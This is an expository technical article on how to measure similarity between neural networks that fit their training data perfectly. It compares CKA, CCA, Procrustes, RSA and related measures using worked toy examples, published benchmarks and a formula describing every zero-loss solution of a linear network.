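# Measuring similarity between neural networks that fit their training data perfectly

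## What a perfect fit settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each label the photograph might have. It computes the output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes on the new list. Each position in that list is a unit (a "neuron" in many papers), and its value for a particular input is its activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training starts from random weights and gradually changes them to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far the outputs on the training examples are from the correct answers.

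Large networks often give the right answer on every training example. Training the same network twice from different random starting weights can produce two such perfect fits with quite different weights. A perfect fit doesn't show whether the two networks reach their answers in the same way, so researchers have built dozens of similarity measures to find out. Most of these compare representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as a table of activations, with one row for each input and one column for each unit. A representation therefore depends on the chosen layer and inputs.

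### Three senses of "perfect"

A zero-loss network is one that fits its training data perfectly, but "perfectly" has three meanings in the literature.

The strictest definition of a perfect fit is zero squared error. Squared error is the sum of squared differences between outputs and targets, so it is zero only when every output equals its target exactly. Finite weights can achieve this.

A much weaker sense of a perfect fit is 100% training accuracy. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest one. Full accuracy requires only that the correct class have the largest logit, by any margin. With ten classes, a network could get every training example right while giving each correct label barely more than a 10% probability.

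The third sense concerns cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. For one example this equals log(1 + e^−m), where the margin m is the correct logit minus the log-sum-exp of the others. The loss is positive for every finite m, so it can approach zero but never reach it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on linearly separable data, the loss falls roughly as 1/t after t steps, while the size of the weights grows as log t, without limit. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found something similar in small nonlinear networks. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, the updates mostly scale up the logits, which lowers the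 loss without changing any prediction.

Training logs sometimes show a cross-entropy of exactly 0.0 because of rounding. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculate that standard code returns a loss of zero once the margin passes about 16.6 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, or about 5.5 in the 16-bit bf16 format. For example, logits of 9, −9 and −9, with the first class correct, have a true loss of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and a computed loss of 0. Barron and colleagues also predict that the margin stops growing near 18.4 with weight decay (a pull on all weights towards zero) and the default settings of the Adam optimiser, and the margins of their small networks on modular addition levelled off at about that value.

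Any comparison depends on which sense of "perfect fit" is meant. Two networks with zero squared error have identical outputs on the training set, while two with 100% accuracy share only their top answers and may give them very different probabilities. A low enough cross-entropy guarantees 100% accuracy. Each wrong answer adds at least log 2 (about 0.69) to the total loss, so if the average loss is below log 2 divided by the number of examples, every answer is correct.

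### Which networks get there

Image classifiers reach full training accuracy routinely. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several standard designs on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with another 10,000 for testing. Four of their results:

| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
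|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, with random cropping | true | 100% | 89.31% |
| AlexNet | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Small Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |

The last row made the paper famous. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a random one and left the images and the training settings alone. The network still fitted all 50,000, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On the test images it did no better than chance. On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels. (The text has AlexNet and the fully connected networks reaching "zero loss" on CIFAR10's random labels too, but the accompanying table puts AlexNet at 99.82% and the smallest of the others at 99.34%. "Perfect" is often a bit loose.)

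The same paper describes a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can reproduce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR10, that takes 103,072 weights. The small Inception network has about 1.65 million, roughly 16 times as many.

The result contradicted a common expectation that a network able to generalise must be too limited to fit noise. It is now interpreted more narrowly than in some of the early reactions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the experiment to show that explanations of generalisation based on architecture alone are too weak, which is compatible with deep networks generalising well. When two networks are compared, a perfect fit does not show whether either one has found a rule or stored the answers case by case. A single network can also do some of each. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still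 fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the fraction randomised.

Small networks trained on arithmetic tasks are the other standard case. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to take two integers below 113 and output their sum modulo 113. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, and the main experiments trained on 40% of them. The networks reach 100% training accuracy early, often long before accuracy on the remaining pairs starts to rise, a delay known as grokking. In some settings without weight decay, accuracy on the remaining pairs never rises.

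Language models usually finish pretraining far from a perfect fit to their training text. *Nothing from Something* (2026) reports final training losses of 2.9 and 2.99 for two models of GPT-2 size, which means they typically gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 5%. One reason is limited capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights could therefore store about 3.6 gigabytes, while the training text for one recent model of that size was about 7 terabytes. Another reason is that the same words continue differently in different documents, and no network can assign a probability near 1 to both continuations. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, found that the loss of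 the OLMo 2 models on their own pretraining data closely matches the models' average uncertainty about the next token. This suggests that the remaining loss comes more from spreading probability across several tokens than from confident errors.

A language model that sees a small corpus many times may come close to a perfect fit. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full, and *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that training loss keeps falling with repeated passes over the same text, well after loss on unseen text reaches its minimum at roughly 9 to 14 passes. However, a model that has just finished ordinary pretraining is not a zero-loss network in any of the three senses.

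### One hidden unit

The simplest network with a hidden layer is linear, with one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden activation is w₁x and the output is w₂w₁x. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the squared error is (w₂w₁ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₂w₁ = 1.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, the hidden activity is 1. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 it is 10, and with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10 it is 0.1. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these networks, because each outputs x for every x. The hidden activity can therefore take any nonzero value even when the outputs agree completely.

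The difference between 1 and 10 is arguably just a change of units, like giving the same length in metres or decimetres. In wider layers, the same freedom can change more than the units. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study linear networks with many hidden units, where the two weights become two matrices. Multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix Q and the second by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. But Q can rotate, stretch and skew the hidden activity, and so change which inputs lie close together there. The full set of zero-loss weights, called the solution manifold, is often larger than the set these changes produce.

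### Agreement on which inputs?

We can give the little network a second input, so that its output is w₂(w₁x₁ + vx₂), and set x₂ to 0 in the one training pair. The weight v then has no effect on the training loss and can take any value. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, a network with v = 0 and a network with v = 5 both fit perfectly. On the input (1, 1), the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 6.

So a claim that two networks behave alike should specify the inputs on which they were compared. Agreement on the training inputs is the weakest claim, and it follows almost automatically when both networks have zero loss. Held-out inputs, which come from the same source but were not used in training, are a harder test. In the table above, the Inception network and the fully connected network both get every true training label right, but their test accuracies are 37 points apart, so they must give different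 answers on at least 37% of the test images. Networks with equal accuracies can also disagree. If two networks each miss 10% of the images, they may miss different ones and disagree on a fifth of the set. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, even close agreement on held-out inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and inputs unlike the training data tend to bring out differences.

The strongest claim is that two networks agree on all possible inputs, but this is usually impossible to verify because nobody can run every possible photograph through them. For addition modulo 113, however, one can try all 12,769 pairs, and for linear networks one can multiply out each network's weight matrices and compare the products.

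### Reordering and rescaling units

Ordinary networks can also compute the same function with different weights, as in the w₁w₂ = 1 example, and Braun and colleagues name two simple ways this happens. The first is permutation. If two units in a hidden layer swap places, each keeping its incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer computes the same sums as before, and only the order of the representation's columns changes. A layer of 200 units, the width in some of Prieto and colleagues' networks, can be ordered in 200! ways, a number with 375 digits. There is no reason to expect unit 17 in one network to match unit 17 in another, so most similarity measures ignore the order.

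The second is rescaling, which works for units with the common ReLU function. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the sum by any positive number c also multiplies the output by c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and any added constant by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged on every input.

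Rescaling can still change how similar two inputs look in the hidden layer. Say two hidden units have activations 1 and 2 for one input, and 2 and 1 for another. The cosine of the angle between these two lists, a common measure of similarity, is 0.8. Now scale up the first unit by a factor of 10. The activations become 10 and 2 for the first input and 20 and 1 for the second, and the cosine rises to 0.99. The two inputs now look nearly the same in the hidden layer, although the network's outputs are unchanged.

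### Same representation, different mechanism

A network's behaviour is its outputs on a stated set of inputs, and its representation at a layer is that layer's activations. Both differ from its mechanism, the sequence of internal computations that produces the output. Identifying the mechanism requires either intervening on the network, for instance by setting a unit to zero and observing how the output changes, or reading the mechanism from the weights.

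Two networks can have identical representations but different mechanisms. Suppose every training example consists of two equal numbers, and the target is that number. Networks A and B both copy the two numbers into two hidden units, but A outputs the first unit and B outputs the second. Both have zero loss, and their hidden representations are identical on every possible input. Yet setting the first unit to zero changes A's output to zero and leaves B's unchanged. The networks also differ on the input (1, 0), where A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. The one-unit networks with hidden activities 1 and 10 are roughly the opposite case, with different representations and, on any sensible account, the same mechanism.

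A high similarity score between two separately trained zero-loss networks may mean that training led both to the same internal structure, but it may also reflect the photographs and labels they share. Activations near the input may still resemble the input, and activations near the output must already separate the classes, so the networks would resemble each other somewhat whatever happened in between. Inputs can affect what a network learns even when the labels are meaningless. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random labels pick up properties of the images, and that this sometimes helps when they later train on new images.

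The difference matters most for interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by its internal workings. Analyzing one network is slow, and much of the value depends on the explanation also holding for other networks, such as the one from the next training run. Matching outputs do not guarantee that it will. "It copies the first number" is true of network A but false of network B, and no training example would reveal the error. A similarity score for their hidden layers would not reveal it either, because the score would be perfect.

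## Choosing a similarity measure and computing it

A similarity measure turns two representations into a single number. Measures can give very different numbers for the same pair of layers, mainly because each ignores different changes. Six of the best known are linear predictivity, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), Procrustes distance, representational similarity analysis (RSA), centred kernel alignment (CKA) and nearest-neighbour overlap. All six are easy to compute by hand on a small enough example.

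### Three small networks

Suppose there are four "one-hot" training inputs, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Their targets are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

Network A has one hidden unit with incoming weights 1, 1, −1 and −1, so its hidden activity on the four training inputs is (1, 1, −1, −1), which the output copies. Network B copies the input into four hidden units, whose outgoing weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Both networks have zero squared error on the training set, and both compute x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, so they agree on every possible input.

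Network C has the same hidden layer as B but a different task, with targets +1, −1, +1 and −1. It fits them with outgoing weights 1, −1, 1 and −1.

It isn't obvious whether A and B should count as similar. A's hidden layer merges inputs 1 and 2, while B's keeps all four inputs apart, but the next layer can get the right answer from either.

In the formulas below, X and Y are the two representations, with one row per input and one column per unit. Most measures start by centring them, subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column. A's only column already averages zero, so it stays the same. In B's table, each 1 becomes 0.75 and each 0 becomes −0.25. The norm ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. After centring, the norm is 2 for A and √3 for B.

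### Fitting one layer to the other

Linear predictivity is the share of the variance in X that a linear regression from Y explains:

R²(Y → X) = 1 − min ‖X − YW‖² / ‖X‖²

The minimum is over all matrices W. A's activity is the sum of B's first two units minus the sum of the other two, so B predicts A perfectly and R² from B to A is 1. B's centred activity varies equally in three independent directions and A's single unit covers only one of them, so R² from A to B is 1/3. A reported R² therefore means little without the direction of prediction.

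Any invertible linear change to the predicting layer leaves R² unchanged, because the regression can undo it. For the predicted layer, only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave R² unchanged. R² also ignores any part of the predicting layer that the regression doesn't need, so B gets a perfect score for predicting A even though the regression uses only one of B's three directions of variation. Regression can also fit almost anything when the predicting layer has more units than there are inputs. One remedy is to fit the regression on some of the inputs and score it on the others. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) does this with five-fold cross-validation.

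CCA treats the two layers alike. It finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the narrower layer has no directions left. With p units in the narrower layer and correlations ρ₁ to ρₚ, the score is

CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²) / p

Some papers average the correlations without squaring them. A has one unit and B can reproduce it exactly, so the only correlation is 1 and the score is 1.

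CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear change to either layer's activity, so a direction that carries a thousandth of the variance counts as much as the one that carries the most. Two variants are meant to correct this. SVCCA runs CCA on only each layer's largest principal components (the directions in which the activity varies most), usually enough to explain 99% of the variance. PWCCA keeps every direction but gives more weight to correlations that account for more of one layer's activity.

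Procrustes distance allows much less fitting. It rotates or reflects one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that remains:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

Here Q is any rotation or reflection, and ‖XᵀY‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which are the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main axes. If one layer is narrower, columns of zeros are added to its matrix until the widths match. Uniform scaling changes the distance unless both representations are first scaled to the same norm. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) uses a normalised version, ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖‖Y‖), which runs from 0 to 1, and reports its arccosine as an angle. For A and B the normalised score is 2 / (2√3), or about 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees.

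Procrustes cannot show whether individual units in the two networks match, because a rotation mixes units freely. Soft matching is a related but stricter measure that only pairs units with units. When both layers have the same width, it amounts to finding the best reordering of one layer's units.

### Comparing how the layers arrange the inputs

The other three measures need no fitting. They look at which inputs lie close together in each layer and compare the two patterns.

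RSA, which comes from neuroscience, lists the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs in each network and then correlates the two lists. Four inputs make six pairs. Using Euclidean distance, A's list has 0 for the two pairs with the same label and 2 for the other four, while B's list has √2 for all six. Correlation with a constant list is undefined, so RSA gives no score for A and B. Exact ties like this rarely occur in real layers, but when all the inputs are nearly equally far apart, the score depends on small differences between the distances.

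RSA's invariances depend on the dissimilarity measure it uses. Wu and colleagues use one minus the correlation between two inputs' activations, and describe the result as invariant to rotation. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists RSA in its default form as not invariant to rotation, and a small example supports this. Two inputs with activations (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a correlation of −1. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives roughly (−0.7, 2.1) and (0.7, 2.1), which have a correlation of +1. Euclidean distance avoids this problem because rotations preserve it.

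CKA compares dot products instead of distances. Each network's similarity matrix, XXᵀ or YYᵀ, holds the dot product for every pair of inputs. CKA multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the norms:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator matches the description because summing the products of matching entries in the similarity matrices gives the same total as summing the squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) show this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

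A's similarity matrix has a 1 wherever two inputs share a label and a −1 everywhere else. B's has 0.75 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it. Multiplying the matrices entry by entry gives four diagonal products that add up to 3, four off-diagonal products for inputs with the same label that add up to −1, and eight products for inputs with different labels that add up to 2, for a total of 4. The norms of the matrices are 4 and √3, so CKA is 4 / (4√3) = 1/√3, or about 0.58.

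CKA ignores rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and constant shifts. Its blind spot is small directions. If uᵢ and vⱼ are the principal directions of the two similarity matrices, and λᵢ and μⱼ are the matching eigenvalues (the amount of variance along each), then

CCA = Σ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²)

Kornblith and colleagues and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) both point out that, apart from the normalisation, CKA is CCA with each overlap weighted by variance. Because of this weighting, CKA can change very little when a layer loses its low-variance directions. Suppose a layer has three directions with singular values of 10, 3 and 3, and a second layer is the same except that it lacks the two smaller ones. The missing directions held 15% of the variance, but CKA between the layers is 0.99. The normalised Procrustes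 score, which adds up singular values without squaring them, is 0.92. CKA also comes out too high when there are few inputs, unless one uses a corrected formula.

RSA and CKA are closer than they look. Wu and colleagues cite a proof that they become equivalent with suitable centring.

Nearest-neighbour overlap finds each input's k nearest inputs in each network, then divides the number of neighbours the two lists share by the number that appear in either. The score, which many papers call the Jaccard similarity, is the average over inputs. With k = 1, input 1's neighbour in A is input 2. In B the other three inputs tie, so choosing among them at random gives an average score of 1/3. With k = 3 the score is 1 for any two networks, since each input has only three others. Rotations, uniform scaling and any distortion that leaves the same inputs nearest don't change the score, so it doesn't measure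 large-scale layout. For example, if one network put the cats next to the dogs and another put them next to the trucks, the cats' scores would still be perfect as long as each cat's nearest neighbours were the same cats in both.

| Measure | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity, first to second | 1/3 | 1 |
| Linear predictivity, second to first | 1 | 1 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes, normalised | 0.58 | 1 |
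| RSA with Euclidean distances | undefined | undefined |
| CKA | 0.58 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1/3 on average | 1 if ties break the same way |

B and C give opposite answers on two of the four inputs, but every similarity score that is defined for the pair is perfect. This is because B and C differ only in their outgoing weights, which none of the formulas include. CKA therefore rates B as more similar to C than to A, even though A and B compute exactly the same function.

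The CKA of 0.58 between A and B doesn't show much either. A one-unit network that solved C's task would have the hidden activity (1, −1, 1, −1). It would have the same CKA (0.58) and CCA (1) with B as A does, even though its CKA with A is 0. B keeps all four inputs equally far apart, so it matches every one-unit solution equally well, whatever the labels were.

### Which differences to ignore

Choosing a similarity measure means deciding which differences between two layers to ignore. The main dispute is whether to ignore differences that an invertible linear map can produce, since such a map can stretch and skew a representation as well as rotate it.

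The argument for ignoring all of them is that the next layer's weights can undo them, as in Braun and colleagues' linear networks, and a change that leaves the network working just as well shouldn't count as a difference.

Kornblith and colleagues reject this, partly for a practical reason. They prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, every measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same score to all representations of full rank (those in which no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'). This is because an invertible matrix can turn any such representation into any other. B comes close to this case, which is why its CCA with two unrelated networks is 1. Some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are training examples.

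Kornblith and colleagues also argue that stretching the inputs along some directions affects training. In linear networks, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. When there are more weights than the data require, the solution it reaches depends on the scale of the inputs. Separately trained networks also seem to agree on which directions have the most variance. When Kornblith and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-10 test images along the first two principal components of the same layer in two networks, the plots looked much alike. A measure invariant to all invertible linear maps discards that agreement, because it gives the same score to two networks that match only in their highest-variance directions as to two that match only in their lowest.

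An alternative is a similarity measure that ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling of the activations. Such a measure still ignores the order of the units. Ignoring rotations also makes sense because the usual random initial weights favour no direction, so rotating the activations doesn't change which training runs are likely.

However, ReLU networks have another symmetry, the rescaling of single units. A measure that ignores both rotations and this rescaling must ignore every invertible linear map, because any invertible matrix is equivalent to a rotation or reflection, then a rescaling of the individual axes, then another rotation or reflection. Rescaling B's first unit by a factor of 10 leaves the output unchanged. CCA between the original and rescaled layers is 1, but CKA is only 0.59, about the same as between A and B. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists a version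 of Procrustes designed for the symmetries of ReLU layers, which ignores unit rescaling but not rotations.

Both arguments have merit because they concern different questions. The argument from the next layer is about what a network could compute from a representation, which stretching doesn't affect. The evidence from Kornblith and colleagues is about what training tends to produce. For someone comparing two training runs, the sizes of the directions are part of the result.

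*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) explicitly defines similarity relative to a chosen family of maps, so the same two layers can count as different if only rotations are allowed and identical if any linear map is allowed. The family can also be too large, since Kornblith and colleagues note that if every invertible map is allowed, all the layers of an invertible network count as the same, including its raw input.

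Almudévar and Ortega also distinguish two meanings of "similar". Two layers are functionally similar for a task if neither contains any information about the answer that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if the same holds for information about the input. A and B are functionally similar for the original labels but not representationally similar, since A's layer doesn't distinguish input 1 from input 2. Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task that depends only on the input, but the reverse doesn't hold. B and C therefore count as functionally similar even though their outputs differ. The definition concerns what an ideal next layer could extract, and such a layer could do either task from either network.

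The measures also differ in how much a high score implies. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA near 1 implies a small Procrustes error (after the best rescaling) and a high R² from ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. There is no similar guarantee in the other direction, and pairs of layers can have a ridge R² of 1 and a CKA arbitrarily close to 0. The toy networks show the same difference between CKA and ordinary regression. With 10,000 one-hot inputs, half labelled +1 and half −1, a one-unit network and a copying network still fit exactly. Regression from the copying network to the one-unit network still gives an R² of 1, but the CKA between them falls to 1/√9,999, or about 0.01. A high CKA is therefore a stronger finding than a high R², but a low CKA doesn't show that one layer lacks information the other has.

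### Tests with known answers

Several groups have tested the measures on networks for which they had some independent reason to call one pair more similar than another.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a 10-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, the most similar layer in another copy should be the one in the same position. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA variants between 1.4% and 15.1%. This result did much to make CKA popular, but it doesn't settle which measure is best. In Transformers, where all layers have the same width, every measure did reasonably well and one form of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

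Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found weaknesses in both families. They used many copies of BERT, a language model, trained from different random seeds. PWCCA was too sensitive to the seed. It measured layer 7 in one copy as further from layer 7 in another copy than from any other layer in its own network. CKA was not sensitive enough to damage. To test this, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the remaining components to measure how much useful information was lost.

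| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Probe accuracy by then (80% when intact) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Chance accuracy was 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA showed anything unusual. Ding and colleagues attributed this to how heavily CKA weights high-variance directions.

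The next test was whether larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy. CKA tracked these differences slightly better than the other measures when the networks differed in layer and seed, and PWCCA did slightly better when components were missing. Procrustes came close to the best measure in both cases. For 100 BERT models that differed only in the seed of their final training stage, all three measures partly tracked accuracy on a set of tricky sentences, with rank correlations from 0.46 to 0.57, even though the representations came from ordinary sentences. So differences between seeds are not always noise. But when the seed of the initial training varied as well, the correlations on two other difficult test sets were only 0.03 to 0.24.

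*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a later and broader benchmark, ran 24 measures through six tests on image, language and graph networks. The test most relevant to zero-loss networks compares networks trained on true labels with networks trained on partly or fully random ones. Two networks from the same group should be more similar than two from different groups. The scores below come from one network type in each field, and a score of 1 means the measure separates the groups perfectly.

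| Measure | Images (ResNet18) | Language (BERT) | Graphs (GraphSAGE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| SVCCA | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Linear regression | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| RSA | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Procrustes | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Several standard measures can distinguish memorised noise from real learning in image networks. None of these six does it well for BERT, although a less common measure, the average cosine between inputs after a Procrustes rotation, scores 0.99 there but only 0.45 on the image networks. Preprocessing also has a large effect. A version of Procrustes that doesn't scale both representations to the same norm scores 0.86 on BERT, compared with 0.49 for the version that does.

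No measure did well throughout. Overall, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation (a related measure) for language models and nearest-neighbour measures for images and graphs. When networks differed only in their seed, even the best measures tracked differences in output only loosely. For ResNet18, the highest of the 24 correlations was 0.45. All the tests except the one that compares layers used only the last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully control what each network learned.

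Wu and colleagues tested whether a similarity measure can separate families of networks. They took 35 image models trained on ImageNet and grouped them by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each measure, they computed d′, the average similarity within a family minus the average similarity across families, divided by the typical spread of those similarities.

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
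| RSA | 3.95 |
| CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit a map, those with more freedom in the fit separated the families less well. Combining all seven into one network of similarities raised d′ to 12.42. RSA ranks first here but was unremarkable in the ReSi benchmark, and SVCCA ranks last here although it was among the best at spotting random labels. The two benchmarks test different things. In a shorter version of the study, *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) concede that grouping by family is a human assumption, and that networks from different families may converge on similar representations. If they do, a measure that detected the convergence would get a low d′. Someone looking for structure that all good solutions share might therefore have reason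 to prefer linear predictivity, despite its poor result.

### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Could a linear readout get from one layer whatever it can get from the other? | Linear predictivity in both directions, scored on inputs left out of the fit | A perfect score can leave most of the predicting layer unused |
| Do the layers contain the same directions, whatever their size? | CCA, or SVCCA if the smallest directions are probably noise | Uninformative once there are as many units as inputs |
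| Are the layers the same apart from a rotation, with small directions included? | Procrustes | State whether the representations were scaled first |
| Do the layers place the inputs in the same overall arrangement? | CKA, or RSA with Euclidean distances | The largest directions dominate CKA, and rescaling a single unit can lower it |
| Does each input have the same close neighbours? | Nearest-neighbour overlap | Depends on k and misses the large-scale layout |
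| Do single units match? | Soft matching | A harmless rotation lowers the score |
| Do the networks behave alike? | None of these: compare outputs on stated inputs | B and C have identical hidden layers and different outputs |
| Do the networks use the same mechanism? | None of these: intervene on units, or exchange layers between the networks | A perfect score is compatible with different mechanisms |

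## Working out how far representations can vary at zero loss

Networks A and B compute the same function, but the CKA between them is only 0.58, and the same small task has infinitely many other solutions. For linear networks with one hidden layer, Braun and colleagues derived a formula that covers every solution. It shows how much the hidden layer can vary at minimum loss and which extra requirements reduce that variation.

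### A formula for every solution

The network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ holds the incoming weights of the hidden units and W₂ holds their outgoing weights (the "readout"). The loss is the mean squared error. Let X hold the training inputs and Y the targets, this time with one column per example. The hidden representation is H = W₁X, and its similarity matrix is HᵀH.

If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower, the loss is at its minimum exactly when

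W₂W₁XXᵀ = YXᵀ

The pairs W₁ and W₂ that satisfy this equation make up the solution manifold. The minimum loss is zero if some linear map reproduces the targets exactly, and such a map always exists when no training input is a weighted sum of the others.

The equation restricts only the product W₂W₁, and only along directions in which the training inputs vary. Invertible changes to the hidden layer often reach only some of the solutions. To describe the rest, Braun and colleagues split the space of possible inputs into three parts:

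- Relevant directions are those that the best linear fit uses.
- Irrelevant directions are those along which the training inputs vary but which the best fit ignores.
- Unobserved directions are those in which no training input has any component.

A and B solve a task with four one-hot inputs and targets +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the only relevant direction is (1, 1, −1, −1). The direction (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates the first two inputs, is irrelevant because both have the same target. A fifth input coordinate that was always 0 in training would add an unobserved direction.

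Every solution then has incoming weights of the form

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

V contains the relevant directions, and S contains the strength with which the best fit uses each of them. Pᵢ and Pᵤ pick out the irrelevant and unobserved parts of an input. Q can be any matrix with linearly independent columns, so the network can rotate, stretch or skew the relevant part. Γ₂ can be any matrix. The one restriction on Γ₁ is that irrelevant activity may overlap with relevant activity in the hidden layer only if enough of it also falls outside the overlap for W₂ to cancel the interference.

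On the training inputs, the last term is zero, which leaves H = Q√S VᵀX + Γ₁PᵢX. Network A has Γ₁ = 0, so its hidden layer carries only the part of the input that the task requires. Network B copies all three irrelevant directions into its hidden layer, and its outgoing weights cancel them. For example, B's output for the direction (1, −1, 0, 0) is 1 − 1 = 0.

### Four types of solution

Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution by what they minimise in addition to the loss.

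| Solution type | Also minimises | Similarity matrix on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost any |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | only one |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | only one, usually a different one |

The small network with output w₂(w₁x₁ + vx₂) and one training pair, input (1, 0) and target 1, lets us picture all four types of solution, because its three weights are coordinates in three-dimensional space. The general solutions have w₁w₂ = 1 and any v, so they form a curved surface. The least-squares solutions are the curve on that surface where v = 0. The minimum representation-norm solutions have w₁ and w₂ both equal to 1 or both equal to −1, and any v, so they form two straight lines. The minimum weight-norm solutions are the two points on those lines where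 v = 0.

Minimum weight-norm solutions are always least-squares solutions, but minimum representation-norm solutions need not be, because they minimize a quantity that depends only on activity on the training inputs, and v never affects this activity. The two minimum-norm types coincide if the training inputs are whitened, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. Otherwise each type has its own similarity matrix.

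The two norms leave so little freedom because both parts of the penalty matter. Stretching a hidden direction by a factor q and shrinking its readout to match multiplies one part of the penalty by q² and divides the other by q², so only one value of q minimizes the total. Activity from irrelevant directions adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so the solution with the smallest penalty has none. Rotations and reflections of the hidden layer remain possible because they don't change the penalty, but they don't change the similarity matrix either.

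For the minimum representation-norm type, this matrix is the matrix square root of YᵀY, the similarity matrix of the targets, when the training inputs are linearly independent. It then doesn't depend on the inputs. For A and B's task, its entries are 1/2 where two inputs share a label and −1/2 elsewhere, which are half the entries of A's similarity matrix. The minimum weight-norm matrix is XᵀVSVᵀX, which still depends on how the inputs are coded.

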